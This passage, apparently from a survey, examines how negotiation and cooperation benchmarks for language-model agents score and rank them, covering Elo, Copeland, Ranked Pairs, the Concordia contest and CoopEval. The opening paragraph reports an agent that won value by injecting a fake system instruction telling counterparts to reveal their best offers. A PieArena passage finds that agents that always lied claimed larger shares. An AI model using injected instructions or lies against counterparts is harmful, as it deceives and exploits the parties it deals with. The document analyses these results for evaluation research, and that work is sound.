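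Different measures also favoured different entries. "Inject+Voss" claimed the most value, so it would have won if that had been the only measure. Its main advantage came from sending counterparts a fake system instruction to list their offers, including their best and final one, a trick that most people would notice. It ranked in the bottom 4% for satisfaction. The overall winner, "NegoMate", analysed its goals and limits before each negotiation. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for satisfaction.

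### When five out of six is enough

With more than two parties, the designer also has to decide how many must accept a deal for it to count as an agreement. In 2024, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published a benchmark based on Scoreable Games, exercises that teach people to negotiate. Six parties must settle five issues about a construction project, such as how tall a tower should be. The base game has 720 possible deals. Each party has a private table that gives every deal a score of up to 100, and a minimum score for an acceptable deal. After 24 rounds, the party leading the project proposes a final deal.

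The deal passes if at least five parties reach their thresholds, including the project leader and one other party with a veto. A stricter score counts only deals that all six can accept. In the base game, 55 of the 720 deals pass the first test and 12 pass the second.

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games* (Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with other models. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal acceptable to at least five of the six parties, followed by the percentage that ended in a deal acceptable to all six. Each model played each version 20 times.

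| Version | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 55 / 5 | 80 / 0 | 85 / 0 |
| Game 1 | 35 / 5 | 25 / 5 | 80 / 30 |
| Game 2 | 15 / 15 | 40 / 40 | 30 / 15 |
| Game 3 | 55 / 55 | 0 / 0 | 80 / 80 |

Mistral-Small almost matched Qwen in the base game but never succeeded in Game 3, the easiest of the four games for GPT-4 in the original study. Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison between models. Some gaps are too small to interpret, since 40% and 30% are two games apart, but chance can't explain a drop from 80% to zero.

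Even within the base game, whether a deal needs five parties or all six changes which model scores higher. Pollo and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Qwen with 16 versions of the prompt, each leaving out different instructions about how to reason. On deals for at least five parties, Qwen scored higher with every version, and its worst result, 80%, was better than GPT-4o mini's best, 65%. On unanimous deals, GPT-4o mini scored higher with 11 versions and tied with Qwen on the other five. Over all 320 games, GPT-4o mini reached 27 unanimous deals and Qwen reached five.

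Qwen's results in the table also mean that every successful deal in its base games left one party below its threshold. Pollo and colleagues added the sum, minimum and product of the parties' scores to check for this. The three measures mostly rose and fell together during the talks, which they took as evidence that no party was dominating. But the measures can move together even if the same party is always left out. It would be more informative to compare the lowest score in the final deal with the threshold of the party that received it.

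A high agreement rate doesn't require much negotiation either. Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple script in which each party in turn changes the current deal, taking the issues in random order, until the deal meets that party's threshold. The script reached a unanimous deal in 47% of base games, far more than GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Two small DeepSeek reasoning models beat the script, at 55% and 65%.

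The agreement rate can rise when one party tries to prevent a deal. When the researchers gave one GPT-4o mini agent that goal, the share of games with a deal for at least five parties rose from 55% to 90%. The other five may have stopped trying to satisfy the saboteur, since the rule lets them leave one party out.

The replication also found two errors in the original scoring code. The code lowered the project leader's threshold by 10 points in every game, although under the prompt's rules the leader earned those points only for a unanimous deal. If the leader's final proposal was unreadable, the code scored an earlier one. Both errors could raise the success rate, so GPT-4's original results of 81% and 33% in the base game are not directly comparable with the newer figures.

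*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) found a smaller reversal in a six-party game with similar rules. Its new method reached full agreement in 62% of 500 trials, compared with 56% for an older method. When agreement among five parties was enough, the older method succeeded more often, 92% to 89%.

### Do the rankings agree?

Several benchmarks from 2026 report more than one of these measures, so we can check whether the choice changes the order of the models. In a price negotiation, counting failures as zero seems to make little difference among the best ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, had 13 language models bargain with a program that followed fixed rules and kept its limit hidden. They separate two parts of an agent's result:

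average share of the surplus = agreement rate × average share in closed deals.

The table shows four of the models and a script that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer. It covers only the talks where a deal was possible.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share in closed deals | Share with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
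| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Script | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

GLM-5.1 ranks first on closed deals, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first when failures count as zero. Both gaps are within or close to the margin of error. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.96. Almost every model closed nearly all its deals, so failures had little effect on the order.

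The agreement rate gives a different ranking, which has a rank correlation of only about 0.05 with the last column. Doubao comes first on agreement but 12th on the share it secures, and the script closes just as many deals as Doubao. When nearly every negotiator reaches a deal, the small differences in agreement rate are almost no guide to how well a model bargained.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online business, ranks them by the share they get in closed deals with honest suppliers. It justifies this by noting that every model settled at least 96% of those talks. It also records the agreement rate, because an agent could otherwise score highest by taking one excellent deal and abandoning the rest. The agents that did best per deal were also the ones that sometimes held out until the talks collapsed.

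PieArena allows a broader comparison, because it measures joint value as well as the share claimed. To measure joint value, Zhu and colleagues had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer with several issues, then divided the joint value they reached by the highest possible. To measure claiming, they had different models negotiate with each other and ranked them by the share they claimed, after correcting for who spoke first and which role each model played. The ranks below are out of 13 models without extra planning software.

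| Model | Joint value | Share, multi-issue | Share, price only | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1st | 4th | 1st | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2nd | 7th | 7th | 95.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7th | 2nd | 2nd | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11th | 1st | 11th | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13th | 5th | 6th | 84.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was best at claiming a share in multi-issue talks, but two copies of it achieved only 80% of the possible joint value, while pairs of business-school students averaged 87%. The rank correlation between joint value and share is 0.17 for multi-issue talks and 0.39 for price talks. With only 13 models, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

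Those columns differ in scenario and opponent as well as in measure. Joint value comes from one job negotiation between copies of the same model, while the multi-issue ranking comes from another job negotiation and a licensing deal between different models. The scenario alone can change a model's rank a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro ranked second for the share it claimed in the job negotiation and tenth in the licensing deal. To isolate the effect of the measure, an evaluator would have to calculate joint value and share from the same negotiations.

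The share that PieArena uses in its ranking has the same weakness as the recruiter's third deal. A model that takes 48 of 80 points (60%) scores higher than one that takes 60 of 120 (50%). A model that bargains hard over each issue but misses the trades between them could therefore rank high for share and low for joint value, although the rankings don't show that Claude Opus 4.5 bargained this way.

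Ranking by share also slightly favours dishonest agents. Zhu and colleagues used language models to judge how often each agent lied and what reputation it would earn. In multi-issue deals against an honest opponent, an agent that always lied would claim a share an estimated 3.2 percentage points larger than an agent as honest as the opponent would. Agents with a better reputation than their opponent tended to claim less. These estimates cover only closed deals, so they leave out talks that failed because the other side stopped believing the agent.

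## Turning results from many games into one ranking

PieArena ranks models separately by joint value and by the share they claim. A benchmark with a single leaderboard has to combine such results, and the method it uses can change how the agents rank even if everyone agrees on the score in each game.

### Putting games on one scale

Suppose one game is scored from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 10. Agent X scores 90 in the first and 2 in the second, while agent Y scores 80 and 6. X leads on raw totals, 92 to 86. Rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 puts Y ahead, with 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 to X's 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. This is because X's lead in the first game is a tenth of the range, while Y's lead in the second is four-tenths.

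This adjustment is called min–max normalisation:

(score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score).

The evaluator has to decide what counts as the lowest and highest score in each game. Limits set by the game's rules stay the same whoever takes part. If the evaluator instead uses the lowest and highest scores that any tested agent achieved, adding an agent can reverse the order of two others. Suppose a third agent, Z, scores 85 in the first game and 10 in the second. The observed ranges are then 80 to 90 and 2 to 10, which gives X a total of 1 and Y a total of 0.5. If Z scores zero in both games instead, X gets 1.33 and Y gets 1.89.

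*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, used in AgentBench, a test of language models. It divides each model's score on a task by the average score on that task, so the result again depends on which other models were tested.

Scaling scores between the lowest and highest payoffs the rules allow can also be misleading if the aim is to measure cooperation. In the four-player public goods round, a player's payoff can range from 5, for the only contributor, to 25, for the only free-rider. On this min–max scale, each player gets 0.25 if nobody contributes and 0.75 if everyone gives everything. A player scores 1 only by keeping all 10 tokens while the other three give all of theirs. A designer can avoid this by setting 0 at what players earn when everyone acts selfishly and 1 at what they earn when everyone cooperates.

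### One large win against seven small ones

Even with normalised scores, one game can decide a ranking by mean score. If agent P scores 0.1 less than agent Q in each of seven games and 0.9 more in an eighth, P's mean is 0.025 higher, so P ranks above Q.

If the scores measure something comparable, such as money, P has earned more and should rank higher. If a gap of 0.9 in a haggling game has no clear relation to a gap of 0.1 in a voting game, counting the games each agent won avoids a meaningless comparison. But counting wins ignores their size, as it did when later researchers ranked Axelrod's programs by wins instead of points.

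### Four ways to rank by comparisons

Lanctot and colleagues treat each game as a voter that ranks the agents, and combine the rankings using voting rules. In their example, agents A, B and C compete in five events. The finishing order is A, B, C in one event, A, C, B in another, C, A, B in two, and B, C, A in the last. A therefore beats B in four events, while C beats A in three and B in three.

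Elo, the rating system used in chess, predicts the chance that agent i beats agent j from their ratings rᵢ and rⱼ:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) ÷ 400)).

After each comparison, an agent's rating changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. If K is 32 and the two ratings are equal, the winner gains 16 points. A winner already rated 200 points higher than the loser gains only about 8. In the five events, A and C each win six of their ten comparisons and end with the same rating, although C beat A more often than A beat C.

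Copeland's method gives an agent one point for each rival it beats in a majority of events, and half a point for each tie. C gets 2 points, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

Under Ranked Pairs, the evaluator lists the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest. In this example, A beats B by three events, C beats A by one, and C beats B by one. The evaluator accepts each result in turn unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. None of these three does, so all are accepted and the ranking is C, A, B.

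Iterative Maximal Lotteries ranks agents using an imaginary game in which two people each pick an agent and receive the margin by which it beats the other's. The evaluator finds the mix of agents that would not lose on average, whatever the other person picks. The agents in that mix form the top level, and the evaluator repeats the process with the rest to find each lower level. C beats both rivals, so it is alone at the top, followed by A and then B.

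The methods differ more when no agent beats all the others. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C in four of nine games, B, C, A in two, and C, A, B in three. A then beats B by five games, B beats C by three, and C beats A by one.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Elo | A first, B and C level |
| Copeland | All three level |
| Ranked Pairs | A, B, C |
| Iterative Maximal Lotteries | One level: C 56%, A 33%, B 11% |

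Ranked Pairs keeps the two larger margins and discards C's narrow win over A. Lanctot and colleagues order agents within a level by their proportions in the mix, shown as percentages in the last row. That would put C first here, although it comes last under Ranked Pairs. C has the largest proportion because it is the only agent that beats A. Reporting the three as tied would be safer.

Near-copies of an agent can also distort some rankings. In one of Lanctot and colleagues' examples, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the field, most of A's and C's results come from close contests with B, so their ratings move closer together, and Elo estimates A's chance of beating C at only about 63%. Copies can also change Copeland rankings. If someone enters a second copy of B in the nine games above, A gets 2 points, each B gets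 1.5 and C gets 1, which breaks the three-way tie. Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries are designed to withstand copies.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested how well some of these methods predict results, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy between people on webDiplomacy. They ranked the players using most of the games, then used the rankings to predict the finishing order in the remaining 3,000. Copeland's method made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. But the players averaged only about four games each, so this result may not apply to a benchmark that runs every agent through every scenario.

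Elo also has a problem in games where players can gain together. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that Elo is defined only for symmetric two-player zero-sum games. Suppose two merchants make a deal worth 6 points to one and 8 to the other. If the evaluator converts their scores into a loss and a win, the first merchant's rating falls. If the talks had failed and left both with nothing, the game would have counted as a draw.

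### The Concordia contest

The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia contest shows how much these choices can matter. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the instructions, memory and code they built around it.

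In the five types of scenario, agents chose a pub with friends, haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, or played short games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. They wrote in plain language what they wanted to do, and a "game master" decided what happened. As in the Melting Pot contest, the organisers scored agents on their own returns and relied on the scenarios to reward cooperation.

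According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page, the organisers planned to rank entries by average returns. The paper mainly uses Elo instead, because randomised settings made the raw scores hard to compare. It also reports scores normalised by each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum. The average agent scored 0.426 on this scale, which the paper cites as evidence of considerable room for progress. But as the public goods example shows, full cooperation need not score 1, so 0.426 doesn't mean that agents achieved 43% of what they could have by cooperating.

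In the first phase, the agents faced unfamiliar scenarios with background players, sometimes as residents and sometimes as visitors. The table shows how six of the 26 entries ranked, a total that includes the organisers' baseline agent. The run-level method treats each run of a scenario as a separate vote instead of averaging the runs first.

| Agent | Elo | Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | "Ranked Pairs" | Run-level |
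|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1st (1588) | 1st | 1st | Joint 1st | Joint 2nd |
| fluffyagent | 2nd (1577) | 5th | 4th | 3rd | 1st |
| super_agent | 3rd (1566) | 2nd | 6th | Joint 1st | Joint 4th |
| taehun_cgcal | 4th (1564) | 4th | Joint 2nd | 8th | 13th |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5th (1562) | 6th | 5th | 5th | Joint 4th |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7th (1553) | 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 6th | 9th |

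The paper says that the same top three emerged under every method, but only in2ai_megamind stays in the top three throughout.

The results labelled "Ranked Pairs" probably come from a different method. Under Copeland's method, in2ai_megamind scored 25, meaning it beat all 25 other entries head to head. Ranked Pairs always puts such an agent alone in first place, but here in2ai_megamind shares first place with super_agent. The published scores behind this column also add up to 325, the number of possible pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores always do. The column may therefore show Copeland scores calculated from individual runs, and the paper's text at one point describes this table as showing the run-level method.

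The ranking method also decided who reached the final. The paper refers to both five and six finalists, but its tables show six: the top five by Elo and the organisers' baseline, rational_agent, which had come 16th. Only four Elo points separated fifth place from sixth, which means an expected win rate of 50.6% for the higher-rated agent. xaurish_v2v_agent would have qualified under Copeland's method or Iterative Maximal Lotteries. The run-level method would have excluded taehun_cgcal, which won the final.

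### From first place to last

In the final, the six agents played with one another. The last column gives their ranks, which were the same under Copeland, Ranked Pairs and Iterative Maximal Lotteries. These Ranked Pairs scores do look like the output of that method.

| Agent | First-phase Elo | Final Elo | Final rank by Elo | Final rank by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 1st | 1st |
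| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | 2nd | 2nd |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 | 3rd | 3rd |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 4th | 5th |
| rational_agent | 1477 | 1459 | 5th | 6th |
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 6th | 4th |

To find the effect of the new partners, we can compare the two phases under the same ranking method. Among these six agents, in2ai_megamind fell from first to sixth by Elo and to fourth by both Copeland and Iterative Maximal Lotteries, while taehun_cgcal rose to first by all three. The choice of method can't explain these changes, but some of them could be luck, since the paper gives no margins of error for the ratings.

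We can isolate the effect of the ranking method by comparing rankings within the final. All four methods give the same top three, so the choice of method didn't affect who won. But in2ai_megamind came last by Elo and fourth by the other methods. It beat both super_agent and the baseline head to head, and those two wins are enough for fourth place by Copeland. We can infer from the Ranked Pairs scores, which are sums of winning margins, that the two wins had a combined margin of only four comparisons, while super_agent beat the baseline by 11. Elo counts every comparison, so two narrow wins did little to offset in2ai_megamind's losses to the top three.

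Elo ratings averaged 1500 in both phases, but the first average covered all 26 entries and the second only the six finalists, so in2ai_megamind's drop from 1588 to 1433 doesn't measure how much worse it played. The gap to the baseline is a better guide because the baseline took part in both phases. in2ai_megamind went from 111 points ahead of the baseline to 26 behind, while taehun_cgcal's lead grew from 87 to 102. Because the average is fixed, the ratings also can't show whether the finalists as a group cooperated more or less than before.

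The winning team said that its agent looked for common ground with others while still considering its own expected profit. The agent in2ai_megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to find the one that best countered its opponents. That approach may have worked better against the organisers' background players than against the other finalists, but the contest didn't test this.

### A scale from defection to cooperation

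CoopEval, the 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, uses a scale on which 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Six language models played every combination of partners in four games, and each was told to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and three others:

- In a three-player public goods game, the multiplier was 1.5.
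- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differed, the lower seller got the lower price plus $2 and the other got the lower price minus $2.
- In a trust game, one player could entrust $4 to another, who quadrupled the investment and could either share the proceeds or keep them.

The scale makes the games easier to compare, but the average can hide exploitation. In the trust game, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. Their average is still 10, so this outcome scores 1, the same as mutual cooperation.

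With no help, the models averaged 0.072. All the newer ones nearly always defected, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

- Repetition: the same partners kept playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's history. In one version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
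- Mediation: players could let a mediator choose for them. A mediator might, for example, cooperate if everyone had delegated and defect otherwise.
- Contracts: players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them.

| Mechanism | Average with equal numbers of each model | Average after selection |
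|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, longer histories | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, so the differences come from how the models used them. Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the benchmark compares particular implementations of them. For instance, the models in the reputation games had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour, and another design might have worked better.

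### Three rankings of the same models

Tewolde and colleagues rank the models by mean payoff, evolutionary fitness, and Marris and colleagues' deviation rating. The table gives all three measures without a mechanism and with contracts. The deviation figures are average ranks over the four games, so lower is better.

| Model | No mechanism: mean | Fitness | Deviation rank | Contracts: mean | Fitness | Deviation rank |
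|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.143 | 0.021 | 3.1 | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.133 | −0.060 | 3.0 | 1.138 | 0.999 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.111 | −0.026 | 3.0 | 0.557 | 0.798 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.090 | −0.061 | 3.8 | 0.778 | 0.714 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.085 | −0.020 | 2.8 | 1.055 | 0.979 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.132 | −0.335 | 5.4 | 0.450 | 0.372 | 4.8 |

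Without a mechanism, the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash comes fifth by mean payoff, second by fitness and first by deviation rating. But apart from the gaps between GPT-4o and the other models, most of the gaps in those columns are too small to be reliable.

A model can also score above 1, but only at other players' expense, because no outcome in these games gives the players a higher average payoff than full cooperation. With contracts, a model can do this by collecting payments.

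In the contract results, one game outweighed three others in ranking Claude and Qwen. Claude earned more than Qwen in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game, by 0.17, 0.36 and 0.45 on the common scale. But in the public goods game, Claude scored −0.31 and Qwen scored 1.55, which put Qwen ahead on the mean. Claude's result in that game had a margin of error of about 1.25, so the order of the two models depends on a very uncertain score.

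### Why cooperators die out

The fitness measure is meant to show what would happen if people kept switching to whichever model earned more. The models start with equal shares of a large population. At each step, a model's new share is proportional to

old share × e^(0.1 × its average payoff against the current population).

After 1,000 steps, a model's fitness is its average payoff against the population that remains.

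Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and half always defects. A cooperator gets 2 from other cooperators and 0 from defectors, for an average of 1. A defector gets 3 from cooperators and 1 from other defectors, for an average of 2. Defectors average one point more than cooperators whatever the mix, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about 9.5% at every step. After 50 steps, cooperators make up less than 1% of the population, and the average payoff has dropped from 1.5 to almost 1 because few cooperators are left to exploit.

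GPT-4o died out in this way when there was no mechanism. Its fitness in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.47 points, compared with 0.9 to 1 for the other models. A player whose opponents all defect earns 1 minus its own rate of cooperation, so GPT-4o must have cooperated about 53% of the time and ranked last because it cooperated more than the other models.

Mechanisms change which behaviour earns more. If partners will play again, a player who defects may lose their cooperation in later rounds. If a mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates to it, it defects against a player who stays out to defect. Models that cooperate reliably then earn more as they become common, and those that often defect become rarer. With contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen were the ones that occasionally defected. In one run of the public goods game, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest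 at the end. Claude rose from fifth on mean payoff to fourth on fitness, and Tewolde and colleagues note that it was sometimes "overly nice" while the defectors were still present.

A model's fitness therefore depends on the rules of the game and on which other models were in the starting population. If two of those models are nearly identical, their way of playing starts with twice the population share of a single model.

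### A rating that ignores the benefit to others

Marris and colleagues designed the deviation rating to avoid this problem with copies. In their setup, each user fields a model, and a lottery recommends a combination of models to the users. The lottery is stable if no user would gain on average by ignoring it and always fielding one particular model. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a user who ignores the lottery and always fields that model, which is zero or less when the lottery is stable. Many lotteries may be stable, so the method selects those that make the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats for the remaining models.

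The ratings are unique, and they don't change if someone adds a copy of a model or if a player's payoffs rise by an amount that depends only on what the others do. The last property matters for cooperation because, in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the 2 points that a player gains from a partner's cooperation depend only on the partner's choice. In a single round, the ratings therefore rank models by how rarely they cooperate, and they would be the same if cooperating helped nobody.

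Mean payoff gives the same order in that game, because the models all face the same partners and differ only in how many points they give up. All three rankings list the six models from least to most willing to cooperate without a mechanism.

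## Checking a cooperation score before relying on it

Even when ranking methods agree, as in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a score may not support the conclusion an evaluator wants to draw from it. Six checks can help, starting with the easiest.

### State the claim

An evaluator should first write down the claim that the score has to support and name a result that would make them give it up. If they can't name one, the claim isn't ready to test. "This model is cooperative" is too vague. A better claim is that the agent gains together with partners who cooperate and doesn't let others exploit it, because this predicts how the agent should do with particular partners.

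In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar starting point for simulations in which language models stand in for people. In their view, a claim that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, a claim about why something happens needs stronger ones, and a claim meant to guide policy needs the strongest.

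They also ask researchers to decide which changes to the set-up are relevant to the claim. If cooperation changes when the payoffs do, the claim may still hold more narrowly. If it changes when someone reformats a paragraph of the prompt as a list, the finding depends on how the researchers built the test.

### Run strategies whose character is known

Before testing a language model, the evaluator can run simple programs through the benchmark and check whether the scoring rule ranks them as the claim requires. Suppose three programs play each other in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the third is tit-for-tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments on points. No program plays a copy of itself.

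Always-cooperate gets 0 points against always-defect, which gets 50. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat get 30 each when they play each other. Tit-for-tat loses the first round to always-defect and then defects too, so it finishes with 9 points to always-defect's 14.

| Scoring rule | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 30 | 64 | 39 |
| Both players' points, over all its matches | 110 | 73 | 83 |
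| Smaller payoff in each match, added up | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Share of its moves that were cooperative | 100% | 0% | 55% |

To support a claim about mutual benefit without exploitation, a score should rank tit-for-tat first. Ranking by own points instead puts always-defect first, because it rewards exploiting always-cooperate. Ranking by both players' combined points reverses first and last place, so always-cooperate comes first even though it got nothing from one of its two matches. The cooperation rate also puts always-cooperate first.

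Adding up the smaller payoff in each match gives the right order, but the evaluator should then try harder cases. For example, a program that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth would beat tit-for-tat by 32 to 27. The smaller payoff would fall only from 30 to 27, so the rule would barely penalise the betrayal.

Simple programs can also reveal problems in the software. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a reply that the software can't read counts as a defection if one retry also fails. Suppose two copies of tit-for-tat play ten rounds, and in round five one player's reply and retry are both unreadable. The other player copies the recorded defection in the next round, the first copies it back, and they take turns defecting until the end. This formatting failure lowers both players' cooperation rates from 100% to 70%.

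Another useful check is to score teams that act at random or can't send messages. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents on 100 tasks in a role-playing video game. In one task, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard makes a staff. Teams running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the tasks, compared with 5.7% for teams that chose actions at random and 22.9% for teams that couldn't send messages. If either of the lower scores had been close to 52%, completing tasks would have been poor evidence of coordination.

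A single agent with all the roles and items had a completion rate of 28.6%. Shu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the tasks need several agents. The evidence is weaker than it seems because each agent takes one action per round, so the lone agent had far fewer actions than a team unless the researchers raised the round limit.

### Rescore the same records

Once the language models have played, the evaluator can score the same games under every rule that fits the claim. A conclusion fails this check if it holds under one rule but not another and nothing in the claim favours the first rule.

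*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 24 games and scored their actions, stated reasoning and messages separately. On an unweighted average over all the games, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ranks first for stated reasoning, sixth for actions and last for messages. Whether it is rated more socially skilled than another model could therefore depend on how the three scores are weighted.

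The researchers' main ranking gives each part of the score equal weight. They tried four other weightings, including one that counted only actions, and the top three models stayed the same. Claims about those three are safer than claims about the reasoning models, which moved up when only actions counted and down when reasoning and messages counted for more.

Measures within one part of a score can also conflict. One M3-Bench game is an auction in which bidders may agree to keep prices low. Its action score falls when bidders gain jointly from collusion and rises when their cartel lasts longer. The score therefore both penalizes and rewards a successful cartel, with equal weight on each measure. Xie and colleagues published whether each measure raises or lowers the score, which makes the conflict easy to find.

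### Change the partners

The ranking of the three simple programs also depends on how many copies of each take part. The next table gives each program's own points when more copies of tit-for-tat join and each copy plays everyone else.

| Copies of tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect | Each tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 64 | 39 |
| 2 | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| 3 | 90 | 92 | 99 |
| 4 | 120 | 106 | 129 |

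With three copies of tit-for-tat, it takes first place from always-defect. With four, even always-cooperate overtakes always-defect, although none of the programs has changed. Tit-for-tat's cooperation rate also rises, from 55% with one copy to 77.5% with three, because more of its partners cooperate.

A score fails this check if the ranking depends on an unjustified mix of partners. When the agents will meet strangers, the mix should resemble those strangers as far as anyone can predict. Otherwise, the evaluator should report each pairing separately. The partners should also include an exploiter, like the one in Welfare Diplomacy.

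### Vary the wording

Ye and colleagues ran their audit on the same ten-round game with the same payoffs. They varied three parts of the prompt:

- Persona: a description of a strategic player who looks for patterns to exploit, written as prose, a bulleted list or a table.
- Framing: standard game-theory language, moral language ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit"), or language about risk.
- Memory: earlier rounds shown as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

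When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the prose one. The same change in format shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each version of the persona had 30 runs.

A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions of each part. The table shows these differences in percentage points, with brackets around those that were not statistically significant.

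| Model | Persona | Framing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | (2.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | (9.0) | (13.8) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | (1.0) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bulleted one. An evaluator who used only the prose persona would have called the model almost perfectly cooperative.

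GPT-5.2's play against always-cooperate changed just as much. In the first audit, it earned 2.00 more points per round with the table persona than with the prose one. Cooperating with always-cooperate earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5, so 2 is the largest possible difference. The model must therefore have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose.

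A benchmark fails the wording check if a change to the prompt's wording that shouldn't matter moves the score by more than the gap between the models being compared. A 20-point gap in cooperation between GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would mean very little if it came from a single prompt, because rewording that prompt might move the score by more than 20 points.

Some of the edits changed more than the layout. The prose persona has the model seek an advantage "while staying competitive", but the list makes staying strategic and competitive a separate instruction. The risk framing describes cooperation as the safer choice, but a cooperator can end a round with 0 while a defector always gets at least 1. A cleaner test of layout would change only the line breaks and punctuation.

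The effect of a prompt's wording also depends on the partner. Switching GPT-5.2 from the prose persona to the list changed its cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed programs, compared with 75.2 against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini also changed more against copies of themselves, but DeepSeek changed less. One likely reason for the larger effects is that a copy can answer a defection with more defection, while three of the four fixed programs ignore what the model does. Testing a new prompt against one fixed partner could therefore miss most of its effect.

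### Look at how the result came about

A team can succeed because one member did all the work, and an agent might cooperate only until it benefits from betrayal. Researchers can use statistical methods such as Measurement Layouts to try to infer abilities from final scores. They can also look directly at the actions, reasoning and messages that led to the result.

Shu and colleagues' measure, causal collaboration effectiveness, is the share of a team's actions that helped it succeed. A language model acting as judge picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then works backwards round by round, marking each action that enabled one it has already marked. The score is

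actions marked as contributing ÷ all actions,

and a failed task scores 0. In one attempt at the staff task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a score of 0.44.

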